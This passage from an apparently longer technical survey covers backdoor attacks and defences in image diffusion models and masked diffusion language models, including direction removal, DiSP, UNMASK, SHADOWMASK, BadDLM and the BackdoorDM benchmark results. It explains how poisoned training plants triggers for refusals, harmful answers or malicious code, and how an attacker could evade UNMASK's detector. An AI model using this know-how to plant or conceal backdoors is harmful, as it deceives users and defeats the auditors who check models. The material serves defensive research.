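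| Input | Activation | After subtraction | After projection | After centred projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | (2, 3) | (−2, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Trigger adds (4, 0) | (6, 3) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Trigger adds (7, 0) | (9, 3) | (5, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Trigger adds (4, 2) | (6, 5) | (2, 5) | (0, 5) | (1, 5) |

The correct result is $(2,3)$ in every row. Subtraction recovers it exactly if the trigger has its average effect, but it shifts a clean picture as far as the trigger would, in the opposite direction, so it needs a good detector. Projection treats clean and triggered inputs alike, so a defender can apply it to every input, but it also removes the clean picture's own component of 2 along the trigger direction. Neither method removes the part of a displacement that is perpendicular to the trigger direction, as in the last row.

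Ahlers and colleagues found that the centred projection helped against BadNets, FTrojan and Blended but could do worse than subtraction against InputAware and WaNet.

A defender can also build the projection into the model by editing each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the layer:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-d\,d^{\top}W$$

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) applies this edit to 33 backdoored image classifiers and reports their clean accuracy, which is missing from the tests of FIRE.

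| Dataset | Attack success rate | Accuracy on triggered images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 84.6% | 95.4% → 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9% → 15.9% | 2.6% → 51.4% | 78.6% → 78.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.0% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 56.4% | 70.7% → 70.4% |

The weight edit reduced the success rate of every attack to below 5%, except the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, which still worked. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so these classifiers apparently kept little useful information along the trigger's direction. Subtracting the direction at a single layer restored the true label of 54% of triggered images on average, compared with 65% for the weight edit, but Karayalçin and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the subtraction. They needed the trigger to find the direction, and they say their method is not meant as a defence.

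Projecting out a trigger direction does more harm when other behaviour also depends on that direction. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that in language models the backdoor's direction overlaps with those involved in refusing harmful requests, so projecting it out also weakens refusal.

Removing a direction and not just a trigger still makes sense, because other patterns can activate the same backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found patterns that did so in classifiers over 90% of the time after repairs had disabled the original trigger.

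### The nearest results in diffusion models

Nobody appears to have published a test of direction removal, activation steering or sparse-autoencoder features against a backdoor in a diffusion model. The closest work removes ordinary concepts.

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, edit the part of cross-attention that turns words into image features. The attention map decides where a token acts, while the product of the value and output matrices, $W_{OV}=W_VW_O$, decides what it contributes there. They split this product, for each attention head, into components:

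$$W_{OV}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component reads the prompt along $u_i$ and writes to the image features along $v_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. To find the components for a style, they compare prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". If $\bar c$ is the average of a prompt's token vectors, a component's score is the size of

$$\sigma_i\big(\bar c_{\text{concept}}\cdot u_i-\bar c_{\text{base}}\cdot u_i\big)$$

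Spectral nullification sets the highest-scoring components to zero. Bae and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with prompts designed to produce nudity. After they removed the top 20% of components, a nudity detector flagged 19% of images instead of 70% on one set of prompts, and 41% instead of 98% on another. UCE, the concept editor that several groups have also tried on backdoors, did worse on the first set (38%) and better on the second (22%).

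The edit removes a fifth of the 12,480 components in Stable Diffusion v1.4's cross-attention layers, or about 2,500, which is far more than one direction. Bae and colleagues found that image quality can suffer when they remove over 30%. A defender who knew a trigger could score components by comparing prompts with and without it. But a backdoor might depend on fewer components than nudity does, or on components in other layers.

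A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, so a defender can turn off one feature. *SAeUron* (2025) removes artistic styles from diffusion models this way, and *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses labelled examples to tie each concept to a feature. In a preliminary test on SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator, *SAEmnesia* raised the rate of successful removal to 64%, from 14% with an unsupervised autoencoder, but recognition of the objects that should have stayed fell from 86% to 45%. Part of that fall may come from the classifiers used to recognise the objects, which were trained on another model's images.

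*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that such edits push activations outside their normal range and leave visible artefacts. Subtracting a fixed vector carries the same risk, as the clean picture at $(-2,3)$ shows. In language models, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies autoencoder features to backdoors, but it relies on comparing the suspect model with a clean counterpart.

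*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) shows that a single direction can carry a backdoor in an image generator. Its attack adds a fixed vector inside the text encoder of Stable Diffusion and FLUX when the trigger is present. Subtracting that vector would cancel the backdoor because the attack works by adding it, so this is little evidence about backdoors that a model learns in training.

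### Drift around the backdoor target

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, provide evidence about learned backdoors in text encoders. They compare the backdoored encoder with a clean one on the same prompt $x$ and call the difference semantic drift:

$$\Delta f(x)=f_{\text{bd}}(x)-f_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

Their main case is a Rickrolling backdoor that turns pictures black and white. Near the target prompt $x_0$, they approximate the drift of a slightly different prompt as

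$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J\,\delta$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the drift changes around the target. They found that $J$ is large near the target and that the drift there varies mostly along a few directions, which is what "low-rank" means. The pattern appeared throughout the encoder's layers. This supports direction removal, because a defender can hope to undo a change that occupies only a few directions without disturbing the rest.

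Chen and Zhu's result supports FIRE's approach indirectly, because they measure the difference between two models on one prompt, whereas FIRE would subtract the difference between a triggered and a clean prompt in one model. The result also depends on the backdoor's target, as the changes spread over many more directions when the backdoor produces a dog.

They also found that the encoder drifts on prompts that don't contain the trigger but describe something close to the target, which limits what removal can achieve. For instance, "a black and white photo of a cat" gave a colour photo. The table compares 120 prompts related to each target with 120 unrelated ones.

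| Backdoor target | Drift on related prompts, relative to unrelated ones |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.4 times |
| Blurry style | 3.2 times |
| Dog | 1.5 times |

With the black-and-white backdoor, images also matched related prompts significantly less well than before, while the dog backdoor showed no significant overall change. Ordinary tests of clean performance miss this damage because few of their captions ask for a black-and-white photo. A backdoor planted through Textual Inversion, which leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged, caused almost no damage of this kind.

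Subtracting a direction only when the trigger appears would leave the cat in colour. Chen and Zhu make the same argument about concept editing, though without an experiment. Projection could be even worse, because the attack trains the encoder to encode the trigger like the words "black and white photo", so the trigger's direction probably points towards that style. Projecting it out would then remove whatever representation of the style the encoder still has. Chen and Zhu suggest realigning the encoder with a clean one on a wide range of prompts, which requires a clean encoder but no direction.

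### What would have to be true for image generators

A classifier's label can be right even if the repair is only roughly right, whereas an image generator has to get the castle's shape, colours and position back. A high ratio $R_\ell$ doesn't guarantee this. Consider a Rickrolling backdoor that replaces the whole description, so that the encoder turns every triggered prompt into the same vector $y$. If $c_i$ is the proper encoding of prompt $i$ and $\bar c$ is the average, the displacement is $y-c_i$, and subtracting its average gives

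$$y-(y-\bar c)=\bar c$$

If a backdoored text encoder maps every triggered prompt to the same encoding $y$, subtracting the mean displacement between clean and triggered encodings gives every user the average clean encoding. The displacements may align almost perfectly if $y$ is far from the encodings of ordinary prompts, but subtracting their mean cannot restore details the user asked for, such as a castle. A defender would have to intervene at an earlier layer, before the encoder discards the description, and show that the repaired encoding still differs from prompt to prompt.

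Timesteps are the main complication for backdoors in the denoiser. A classifier runs each layer once per image, but the denoiser runs its layers at every timestep, so the direction would need a separate estimate each time:

$$\hat b_{\ell,t}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_\ell(x_{i,t},t,c'_i)-h_\ell(x_{i,t},t,c_i)\big]$$

Both terms have to use the same latent $x_{i,t}$. If they came from separate runs, the triggered latent would soon contain part of the backdoor target, and the difference would mix the trigger's current effect with its earlier ones. The cosine similarity between $\hat b_{\ell,t}$ at different timesteps would show whether one direction is enough for all of them. Li and colleagues, whose detector learns a model's normal dynamics, found that these dynamics depend strongly on the timestep, so a single direction is less likely to be enough.

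Small errors can also add up. Li and colleagues bound the deviation $e$ from a clean run by

$$\|e_{t+1}\|\le L_t\|e_t\|+\|\delta_t\|$$

where $t$ now counts the steps of generation, $\delta_t$ is the disturbance at a step and $L_t$ is the most that the step can amplify an existing deviation. If a repair leaves 2% of the trigger's displacement at each of 50 steps and nothing amplifies it, the total can reach one full step's displacement. Guidance would enlarge it further.

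The timestep problem doesn't affect the text encoder, which runs once per image, or the matrix $W_{OV}$, which is the same at every step, although the attention weights that multiply its output change. A black-and-white backdoor in the text encoder would be a natural first test, with ordinary requests for black-and-white photos among the clean prompts.

The direction would also have to work at any position in the image. A patch always appears in the same corner, but a dog that becomes a cat can be anywhere, so averaging over whole activation maps would blur the shift in activations. A defender could estimate one vector over channels and apply it only where the dog is, which would also require a mask to locate it.

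Some attacks may not have a single trigger direction to subtract. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses a region of meaning as its trigger rather than specific words, so different prompts can reach that region from different directions. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) plants backdoors for several concepts in one model, and each might need its own direction. Removing many directions degrades clean images more.

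## Token masking in diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made up entirely of mask tokens, which stand for unknown words. At each step, it predicts all the masked tokens in parallel, keeps some of its predictions and masks the rest again. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, a well-known model of this type. LLaDA and its successor in *LLaDA-V* (2025), which also takes images, keep the predictions they are most confident about. Masked diffusion models are trained to restore randomly masked tokens in text. A defender can therefore hide a suspicious token by replacing it with a mask token, which the model has already learned to handle.

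Image diffusion models have no mask token. Gaussian noise slightly corrupts every value of a latent, whereas a token in a language model is either intact or masked.

### DiSP: answering with part of the image hidden

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DiSP, a defence for models that answer questions about images. A vision encoder and a small network called the projector turn the image into vision tokens, which enter the language model with the question. The backdoor comes from poisoned training data. In most tests, the trigger was a black 20-by-20-pixel square that made the model refuse to answer, start its answer with a fixed marker string, or call a dog a boat.

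The defender has all the training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. DiSP runs the compromised model on every example with some of the vision tokens masked, and replaces the original answers with the model's new ones. If the mask hides the trigger, the model describes the image correctly. DiSP then fine-tunes the model on the full images, including any triggers, paired with the new answers.

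To choose which tokens to mask, DiSP estimates how much each one affects the model's first predictions, while the whole answer is still masked. The score of vision token $i$ is

$$s_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F J_i\,\Delta e_i,\qquad F=\text{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

Here $\Delta e_i$ is the difference between the token's embedding and the mask token's, $J_i$ describes how the model's output scores respond to small changes in that embedding, and $p$ contains the predicted word probabilities. The token's score approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions with and without the token. DiSP masks the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in LLaDA-V and 50% in a second model, LaViDa.

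The approximation holds for small changes, and replacing a whole token isn't a small change. But the approximation is fast to compute because a few random probes give the scores of all the tokens at once.

The choice of which tokens to mask matters a lot. When Wan and colleagues masked random tokens instead, or none, the attack success rate stayed at 88% or more. This is unsurprising for a small patch, because if it covered four vision tokens, masking 30% of vision tokens at random would hide all four less than 1% of the time.

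The table shows results before and after the full repair. MMMU is a benchmark of exam-style questions about images. The last column shows the results after Wan and colleagues removed every poisoned example and continued training on the rest.

| Model and backdoor | Attack success rate | MMMU accuracy | Attack success rate with perfect filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V, refusal | 98.5% → 1.0% | 48.4% → 49.4% | 95.0% |
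| LLaDA-V, inserted text | 92.5% → 0.5% | 49.6% → 49.2% | 74.5% |
| LLaDA-V, dog to boat | 94.5% → 0.5% | 47.2% → 47.6% | 78.5% |
| LaViDa, refusal | 93.5% → 1.5% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 59.5% |
| LaViDa, inserted text | 93.5% → 0.0% | 41.9% → 43.0% | 0.0% |
| LaViDa, dog to boat | 90.0% → 1.0% | 41.3% → 41.3% | 26.0% |

Each success rate comes from 200 triggered images, so 0.5% is one image and the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Clean performance also held up on five other benchmarks. But the new answers describe partly hidden images and may leave out details. MMMU is mostly multiple-choice, so it wouldn't show whether the repaired model's descriptions became less detailed.

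The comparison with filtering overstates DiSP's advantage. A model that Wan and colleagues trained only on clean examples had an attack success rate of 0%, so the filtered runs must have started from the compromised weights. A defender who controls the training could start again from the original weights instead. DiSP's real advantage is that nobody has to identify the poisoned examples.

DiSP also worked against a patch of noise, patches in all four corners, and a faint picture blended over the whole image, with attack success rates of at most 0.5%. It worked against the blended trigger even though masking 30% of the tokens leaves about 70% of that trigger visible, perhaps because only a few of the affected tokens matter to the backdoor.

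Both the attacks and the repairs trained only the projector, and retraining it might not remove a backdoor in the language model. The defender also has to choose how much to mask. Masking too little leaves the trigger active, while masking 75% made LLaDA-V refuse to answer more often, probably because too little of the image remained. Wan and colleagues don't explain how to choose the amount without triggered examples, and they didn't test an attack designed to survive DiSP.

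### Attacks that change the masking process

Two attacks on text models interfere with the masking. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SHADOWMASK, which uses the trigger as a second mask token. In a poisoned example, each token of the attacker's text stays visible with probability $\alpha_t$. Otherwise it becomes the trigger with probability $\rho$ or the ordinary mask with probability $1-\rho$. The model learns to turn the trigger into the attacker's text, much as a BadDiffusion model learns to turn shifted noise into the target image. Cao and colleagues report success rates close to 100%.

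Zhai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *BadDLM*, mask the words of the backdoor target more often than the rest of the answer. If the ordinary masking rate is $\rho$, these words have the rate $\rho_\lambda$, where

$$\text{logit}(\rho_\lambda)=\text{logit}(\rho)+\lambda$$

With $\lambda=2$, for example, a masking rate of 50% becomes 88%. The model is therefore trained more on filling in those words when the prompt contains the trigger. The four targets are a brand name, a chosen tone or bias, answers to harmful requests, and malicious code.

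### Scoring each prompt token

UNMASK, from Wang and colleagues, detects triggered prompts, locates the trigger and removes the backdoor. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean prompts but doesn't need to know the trigger. UNMASK assumes that a trigger strongly affects the answer and is largely unrelated to the words around it.

To measure a token's influence, UNMASK masks it and compares the model's predictions before and after, with the whole answer still masked. If $p^j$ is the predicted distribution at answer position $j$ and $p^{j,(-i)}$ is the same prediction with prompt token $i$ masked, then

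$$\text{Infl}_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{K}_i}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^j\,\|\,p^{j,(-i)}\big)$$

The set $\mathcal{K}_i$ contains the $K=5$ positions that change most. Averaging over all 128 answer positions would hide a trigger that changes only a few words.

The independence score uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how likely a word is in its context with how likely it is without any:

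$$\text{PMI}_i=\log\frac{c_i}{m_i},\qquad \text{Ind}_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\text{PMI}_i}}=\frac{m_i}{m_i+c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the probability the model gives to the token when only that token is masked, and $m_i$ is its probability when the whole prompt is masked. Independence is close to 0 for a word that the context predicts well, 0.5 if the context makes no difference, and higher if the context makes the word less likely. The suspicion score is the product:

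$$\phi_i=\text{Infl}_i\times\text{Ind}_i$$

UNMASK flags a prompt if its highest-scoring token exceeds a threshold, and reports that token as the suspected trigger.

The following numbers are invented. The prompt is "sudo write a poem about the sea", "sudo" is the trigger, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Token | Influence | $c_i$ | $m_i$ | Independence | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo | 4.0 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
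| poem | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

"Poem" changes the answer a lot, but the context "write a … about the sea" makes the word about a hundred times more likely, so its score is tiny. UNMASK could wrongly flag a harmless prompt if the topic were less predictable. If the poem were about an armadillo, the context might only triple the probability of "armadillo", which gives an independence of 0.25. With an influence of 2.4, the word would score 0.6, and UNMASK would flag it.

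For a target false-positive rate of 5%, Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the third-highest score among 50 clean prompts. If new clean prompts resemble those 50, each has a 3 in 51 (5.9%) chance of exceeding the threshold. The rates they measured on unpoisoned models, between 5.2% and 7.6%, fit this estimate well.

The check needs a single batch of predictions, one for each masked token plus two more. It took 0.09 to 0.95 seconds per prompt. Generating a full answer took 5 to 63 times as long when the model handled one prompt at a time.

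### Why the first step is usually enough

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to check only the first step. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the complete answer with and without the suspected token, and let $P_t$ and $Q_t$ be the corresponding distributions of the part already revealed at step $t$. The influence that the token still has over the rest is then

$$R_t=\text{KL}(P,Q)-\text{KL}(P_t,Q_t)$$

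This is greatest when nothing has been revealed. But the result applies to the whole answer, whereas UNMASK compares one position at a time. Suppose two words of the answer are each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and the trigger makes them disagree instead of agree. The probabilities for each word alone stay at 50%, so UNMASK would measure no influence.

Such cases may be rare. In three backdoored models, the trigger's influence peaked within the first 8 of 128 steps for 86% to 99% of prompts. Early words also matter because the model can't correct them later, a limitation that *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) describes for this kind of decoding.

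### Detection and harder triggers

Wang and colleagues tested 40 backdoors, 8 from BadDLM and 32 from SHADOWMASK, with 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each. At a false-positive rate of 5%, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts on average. The best of the seven methods they adapted from other kinds of model detected 54.8%. That method flags prompts whose words are assigned low probability by the model, without checking whether those words affect the answer. UNMASK also located the trigger correctly in 94% to 100% of triggered prompts.

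A false-positive rate of 5% would be too high for most services, because triggered prompts are presumably rare. One hundred clean prompts per backdoor are too few to measure how well the method works at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The main tests also used conspicuous triggers, such as "sudo" at the start of a prompt or "widdershins" at a random place. Wang and colleagues therefore retrained BadDLM's code backdoor with "please", "given" and "function" as triggers. UNMASK detected all three every time at the same false-positive rate. The backdoor never activated on clean prompts, even though "function" appears in 15% of ordinary coding instructions. It apparently responded to the word only at the start of the prompt, where it is out of place, so a common word in its usual place would be a harder test.

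Triggers of several tokens are harder to detect because masking one token leaves the others in place. The remaining tokens can keep the backdoor active and make the masked token easier to predict. The table shows detection rates for phrase triggers in LLaDA, again at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Trigger | Code | Harmful requests | Tone or bias | Brand name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sudo ocean" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
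| "ember glacier" | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| "beautiful butterfly gone" | 100% | 93% | 98% | 61% |

The three-word phrase gave the worst result, and Wang and colleagues did not test longer ones. Masking several neighbouring tokens together might help, but it would require more predictions per prompt.

They also tried an adaptive attack that added a penalty to the attacker's training loss for differences between first-step predictions with and without the trigger. The attack success rate fell from 82% without the penalty to 6% at a weight of 0.5 and 2% at a weight of 5. Hiding the trigger's influence therefore destroyed this backdoor, but they report no success rates for weights between 0 and 0.5, where an attacker might find a compromise between hiding the trigger's influence and keeping the attack effective.

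An attacker could target the independence score instead. UNMASK takes both $c_i$ and $m_i$ from the suspect model, which the attacker trained. The attacker could train the model to predict "sudo" whenever that position is masked and the rest of the prompt is visible. In the invented example, raising $c_i$ to 0.04 would lower the independence to 0.001 and the score to 0.004. Normal use never masks the prompt, so users might not notice the change. Wang and colleagues didn't test this attack.

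A defender who has a clean base model would block this by taking the probabilities from that model, but doing so doesn't always work well. With a clean base model, UNMASK still detected 99% of BadDLM prompts but only 46% of SHADOWMASK prompts. This is odd, because an unpoisoned model should give better estimates of whether a word fits its context. The independence score probably also picks up traces that SHADOWMASK leaves in the poisoned model.

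### Removing the backdoor

UNMASK removes the backdoor by self-distillation, with a frozen copy of the compromised model as the teacher. Let $x$ be a clean prompt and $x'$ the same prompt with the trigger inserted. The loss is

$$L=\sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^j_{\text{tea}}(x)\,\|\,p^j_{\text{stu}}(x')\big)+\beta\sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^j_{\text{tea}}(x)\,\|\,p^j_{\text{stu}}(x)\big)$$

with $\beta=1$. The second term protects the model's behaviour on clean prompts. Training takes 600 steps on 512 unlabelled clean prompts. It updates only LoRA parameters, small matrices added to the model's existing weights.

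The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged whether each answer showed the target behaviour and rated the answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5. The table shows the values before and after the repair for the two models used with both attacks.

| Backdoor | LLaDA, attack success rate | LLaDA, utility | Dream, attack success rate | Dream, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDLM, code | 100% → 0% | 2.84 → 2.76 | 97% → 0% | 3.44 → 3.49 |
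| BadDLM, harmful requests | 89% → 5% | 3.88 → 4.14 | 87% → 4% | 3.46 → 3.39 |
| BadDLM, tone or bias | 88% → 0% | 3.98 → 3.90 | 99% → 0% | 3.65 → 3.65 |
| BadDLM, brand name | 96% → 0% | 3.37 → 3.40 | 92% → 1% | 3.76 → 3.38 |
| SHADOWMASK, average of 8 | 99% → 0% | 4.20 → 4.25 | 99% → 0% | 3.87 → 3.93 |

The average attack success rate, including two further models with SHADOWMASK backdoors, fell from 95% to 1%, while average utility barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. Utility fell clearly in one case, by 0.38 points for Dream with the brand-name backdoor. The utility scores for harmful requests are hard to interpret because the clean prompts in that test are themselves harmful requests.

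The repair teaches the model to ignore a word that users may need. "Sudo", for example, is a real command that people ask coding models about, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired model could still answer such questions. A defender should therefore insert a suspected trigger into several other prompts before starting the repair. If the answers don't change in the same suspicious way, the word is probably harmless. When the trigger is a phrase, UNMASK reports only one token, and the repair wasn't tested on phrase triggers.

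### What carries over to image generators

The masks in DiSP and UNMASK hide token positions in a single input without switching off channels or removing anything from the model. The backdoor therefore stays until fine-tuning changes the projector weights in DiSP or the LoRA parameters in UNMASK. Masking can still protect a service temporarily. With 45% of the vision tokens hidden, backdoored LLaDA-V models kept about 90% of their MMMU accuracy.

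The influence score is the part of UNMASK that is easiest to apply to image generators. NaviT2I already does something very similar by replacing prompt words with padding and comparing activations in the first denoising step.

The independence score doesn't apply directly to Stable Diffusion, because the model can't predict a missing word in its prompt. A separate language model could supply the probabilities the score needs. UNMASK's results with a clean base model suggest that this would work against some attacks but poorly against others.

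DiSP's masking is harder to transfer to image generators. Its model takes an image and produces text, so it doesn't have to fill in the hidden part of the image. An image generator has to draw every position, which is why Spatial Attention Unlearning needs a clean latent to replace the patch. Some image generators do build images from discrete tokens, starting from masked positions as text diffusion models do. MMaDA, one of the four models in the UNMASK tests, can generate images this way, but the tests covered only its text answers.

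## Tests by others: benchmarks, hidden triggers and adaptive attackers

Most success figures for these defences come from the people who designed them. Outside tests come mainly from a benchmark and from papers on new attacks. Attackers have the opposite bias from defenders, because their backdoor looks stronger when a defence fails, and they have little reason to tune the defence carefully.

### Fixed-picture backdoors in BackdoorDM

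Lin and colleagues implemented nine attacks and four defences in BackdoorDM. Elijah and T2IShield repair the model, while the other two defences act on its input. TERD screens the starting noise, and the fourth defence replaces words in the prompt with synonyms.

For backdoors that always produce the same picture, the benchmark reports the mean squared error between the generated images and the attacker's picture instead of an attack success rate, so a higher error after the defence is better. The table adds the published changes to the starting values. The first four attacks ran on small models trained on CIFAR-10, and VillanDiffusion's text version ran on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The hidden noise trigger comes from *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024).

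| Defence | Attack | Error from the backdoor target | FID, clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | BadDiffusion | 0.02 → 0.36 | 18.2 → 18.6 |
| Elijah | TrojDiff | 0.07 → 0.11 | 19.7 → 31.4 |
| Elijah | VillanDiffusion, noise trigger | 0.03 → 0.16 | 13.5 → 15.0 |
| Elijah | Hidden noise trigger | 0.095 → 0.095 | 58.2 → 18.9 |
| T2IShield | VillanDiffusion, text trigger | 0.001 → 0.161 | 28.8 → 64.6 |
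| Rewording | VillanDiffusion, text trigger | 0.001 → 0.081 | 28.8 → 138.8 |

Elijah did well against BadDiffusion and barely degraded clean images. Against TrojDiff, it degraded clean images much more and changed triggered ones only slightly. The TrojDiff error is hard to interpret, though, because it stayed at 0.07 whether the attacker poisoned 10% or 90% of the data, so something other than failed triggers probably contributes to it.

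FID can be very misleading on its own, as the hidden trigger results show. Elijah greatly improved clean quality but left the backdoor unchanged. The improvement presumably came from the clean training in Elijah's repair, since the benchmark's version of this model was poor to begin with. Li and colleagues report an FID of about 12 and an error of 0.003 for their own version, so Lin and colleagues were testing a much weaker copy of the attack.

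The benchmark's results also show that simply changing the sampler can counter some backdoors about as well as Elijah does, although neither Lin and colleagues nor Elijah's inventors treat this as a defence. When Lin and colleagues switched the BadDiffusion model to DDIM, a common fast sampler, the error rose to 0.36, the same as after Elijah's repair, and FID improved to 14.5. Li and colleagues also found that BadDiffusion's backdoor stops working under DDIM. With three fast samplers, VillanDiffusion's error rose to 0.14, close to the 0.16 that Elijah achieved. Elijah's repair therefore achieved little more on these two models than a different sampler did. Changing the sampler did nothing against TrojDiff, however, and an attacker can train a backdoor for the samplers that people use.

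In the benchmark, TERD correctly classified all triggered and clean noise for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. This confirms the TERD paper's main result for conspicuous triggers such as a grey box. The benchmark did not include a test of TERD on the hidden trigger.

### Object swaps in BackdoorDM

For backdoors that turn a dog into a cat, GPT-4o checked whether the cat appeared. It also scored clean accuracy, the share of details in an ordinary prompt that appear correctly in the image. DreamBooth, unlike Textual Inversion, fine-tunes the model itself on a few pictures.

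| Attack | Success rate before | After T2IShield | After rewording | Clean accuracy before | After T2IShield | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 0% | 100% | 83.4% | 0% | 83.6% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 0% | 83.3% | 83.9% | 0% | 83.7% |
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 0% | 40.0% | 84.3% | 0% | 84.2% |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 0% | not reported | 70.9% | 0% | not reported |
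| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 0% | 45.0% | 83.0% | 0% | 83.2% |

The T2IShield columns can't be taken literally, because a clean accuracy of zero would mean that the model got no detail of any ordinary prompt right after any of five different attacks. T2IShield's own tests found that images stayed fairly close to the clean ones after editing, and even the benchmark's FID of 65 on VillanDiffusion suggests that the model was damaged but not destroyed. Lin and colleagues don't explain the zeros. An error in the implementation or the scoring seems more likely than a real result, so these figures are no evidence for or against T2IShield.

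All four success rates after rewording are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that they come from about 60 images or fewer. This could also explain part of the FID of 139 in the first table, because small samples raise FID. Even with 60 images, the rise from 40% to 83% for BadT2I is too large to be chance. The defence may have put the backdoor target into the prompt itself, because it finds synonyms by the similarity of word embeddings, and "cat" is a close neighbour of "dog".

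For Rickrolling, the benchmark contradicts Chew and colleagues, who reduced the attack's success rate to zero by rewording prompts. But the benchmark used only synonyms. Rickrolling's trigger is a foreign letter that looks like an "o", so a fair test would have included the separate version of Chew and colleagues' defence that replaces lookalike letters.

The benchmark is more informative about the signals that detectors rely on. Lin and colleagues plotted the attention maps for several backdoors, and the maps clearly became alike when the target was a fixed picture. With EvilEdit, each word's map stayed distinct, which supports Zhai and colleagues' objection to the assumption behind T2IShield. Lin and colleagues suggest looking instead for a mismatch between a word and the region its map highlights, such as a map for "dog" that outlines a cat, but they didn't build such a detector.

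They also compared how strongly neurons activated on clean and triggered inputs. In a BadDiffusion model, a few neurons in the first layers reacted much more strongly to the trigger at the start of generation, and the difference then faded. This fits Diff-Cleanse, which looks for backdoor channels at the highest timesteps. In a text-to-image model with a DreamBooth backdoor, the activations were similar at first and differed more as generation went on. NaviT2I checks only the first step, so it would miss much of this difference. This fits its poor result on a personalisation backdoor in Wang and colleagues' tests. However, the late differences may partly reflect the cat forming in the image rather than the trigger itself.

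### Fine-tuning, clipping and Elijah against an invisible trigger

Li and colleagues designed their trigger so that a person looking at the noise wouldn't notice it. They tried four defences on models trained on CIFAR-10, and all four failed.

The first was ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, the simplest baseline for repair. After five epochs on the whole clean training set, triggered outputs still had an error of only 0.007 from the target, compared with 0.002 to 0.003 for comparable models before any defence. Five epochs is short for models that had trained for 400, but the result agrees with earlier fine-tuning tests in the BadT2I and Elijah papers.

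Fine-tuning on clean images relies on the model losing behaviour that training no longer reinforces. The clean images never contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't penalise the backdoor, which weakens only if the weights it uses change for other reasons. A defence that reports a lower attack success rate should therefore be compared with fine-tuning of the same length, although fine-tuning is a weak baseline.

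The second defence was adversarial neuron pruning, which Li and colleagues used only to recover the target picture, as BadDiffusion did. The perturbed models collapsed and produced black or meaningless images, with an error of 0.19 to 0.28 from the true target. Disturbing the weights therefore did not reveal the target as assumed. This result is not evidence for or against pruning channels in the way Diff-Cleanse does.

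Clipping made almost no difference:

| Poison rate | Error from the target, without clipping | With clipping | FID, without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.0035 | 11.76 | 11.76 |
| 30% | 0.00006 | 0.00009 | 14.98 | 14.98 |
| 50% | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 18.31 | 18.33 |

Clipping works only if the backdoor pushes the model's estimate of the finished image outside the range of pixel values, as BadDiffusion's does. The loss that Li and colleagues give implies that the estimate should never be further from the target than the size of the trigger, which was at most 0.2, so clipping removes very little. It would also remove little with a visible trigger trained with this loss, so the failure has less to do with invisibility than the paper suggests.

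In the one model for which Li and colleagues show results, Elijah reconstructed a noisy, incorrect trigger, and noise containing it produced only black images. Elijah relies on the assumption that a backdoored network responds distinctively to its trigger at the highest timestep. Judging by the same loss, this network treats the whole trigger as noise at that timestep, much as a clean network would. Elijah's search would therefore have almost nothing to find. Its weak detection of VillanDiffusion models with fast samplers may have a similar cause.

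Li and colleagues also put a backdoor in an image-editing model that takes a picture with a hole in it and a prompt describing what should fill the hole. If the picture contains the trigger, the model produces the attacker's picture regardless of the prompt. FID on clean inputs was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for a clean model. Elijah can't work here because the starting noise is normal, and detectors that search the prompt for a trigger have nothing to find. T2IShield's first detector might still detect that no word in the prompt affects the image, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

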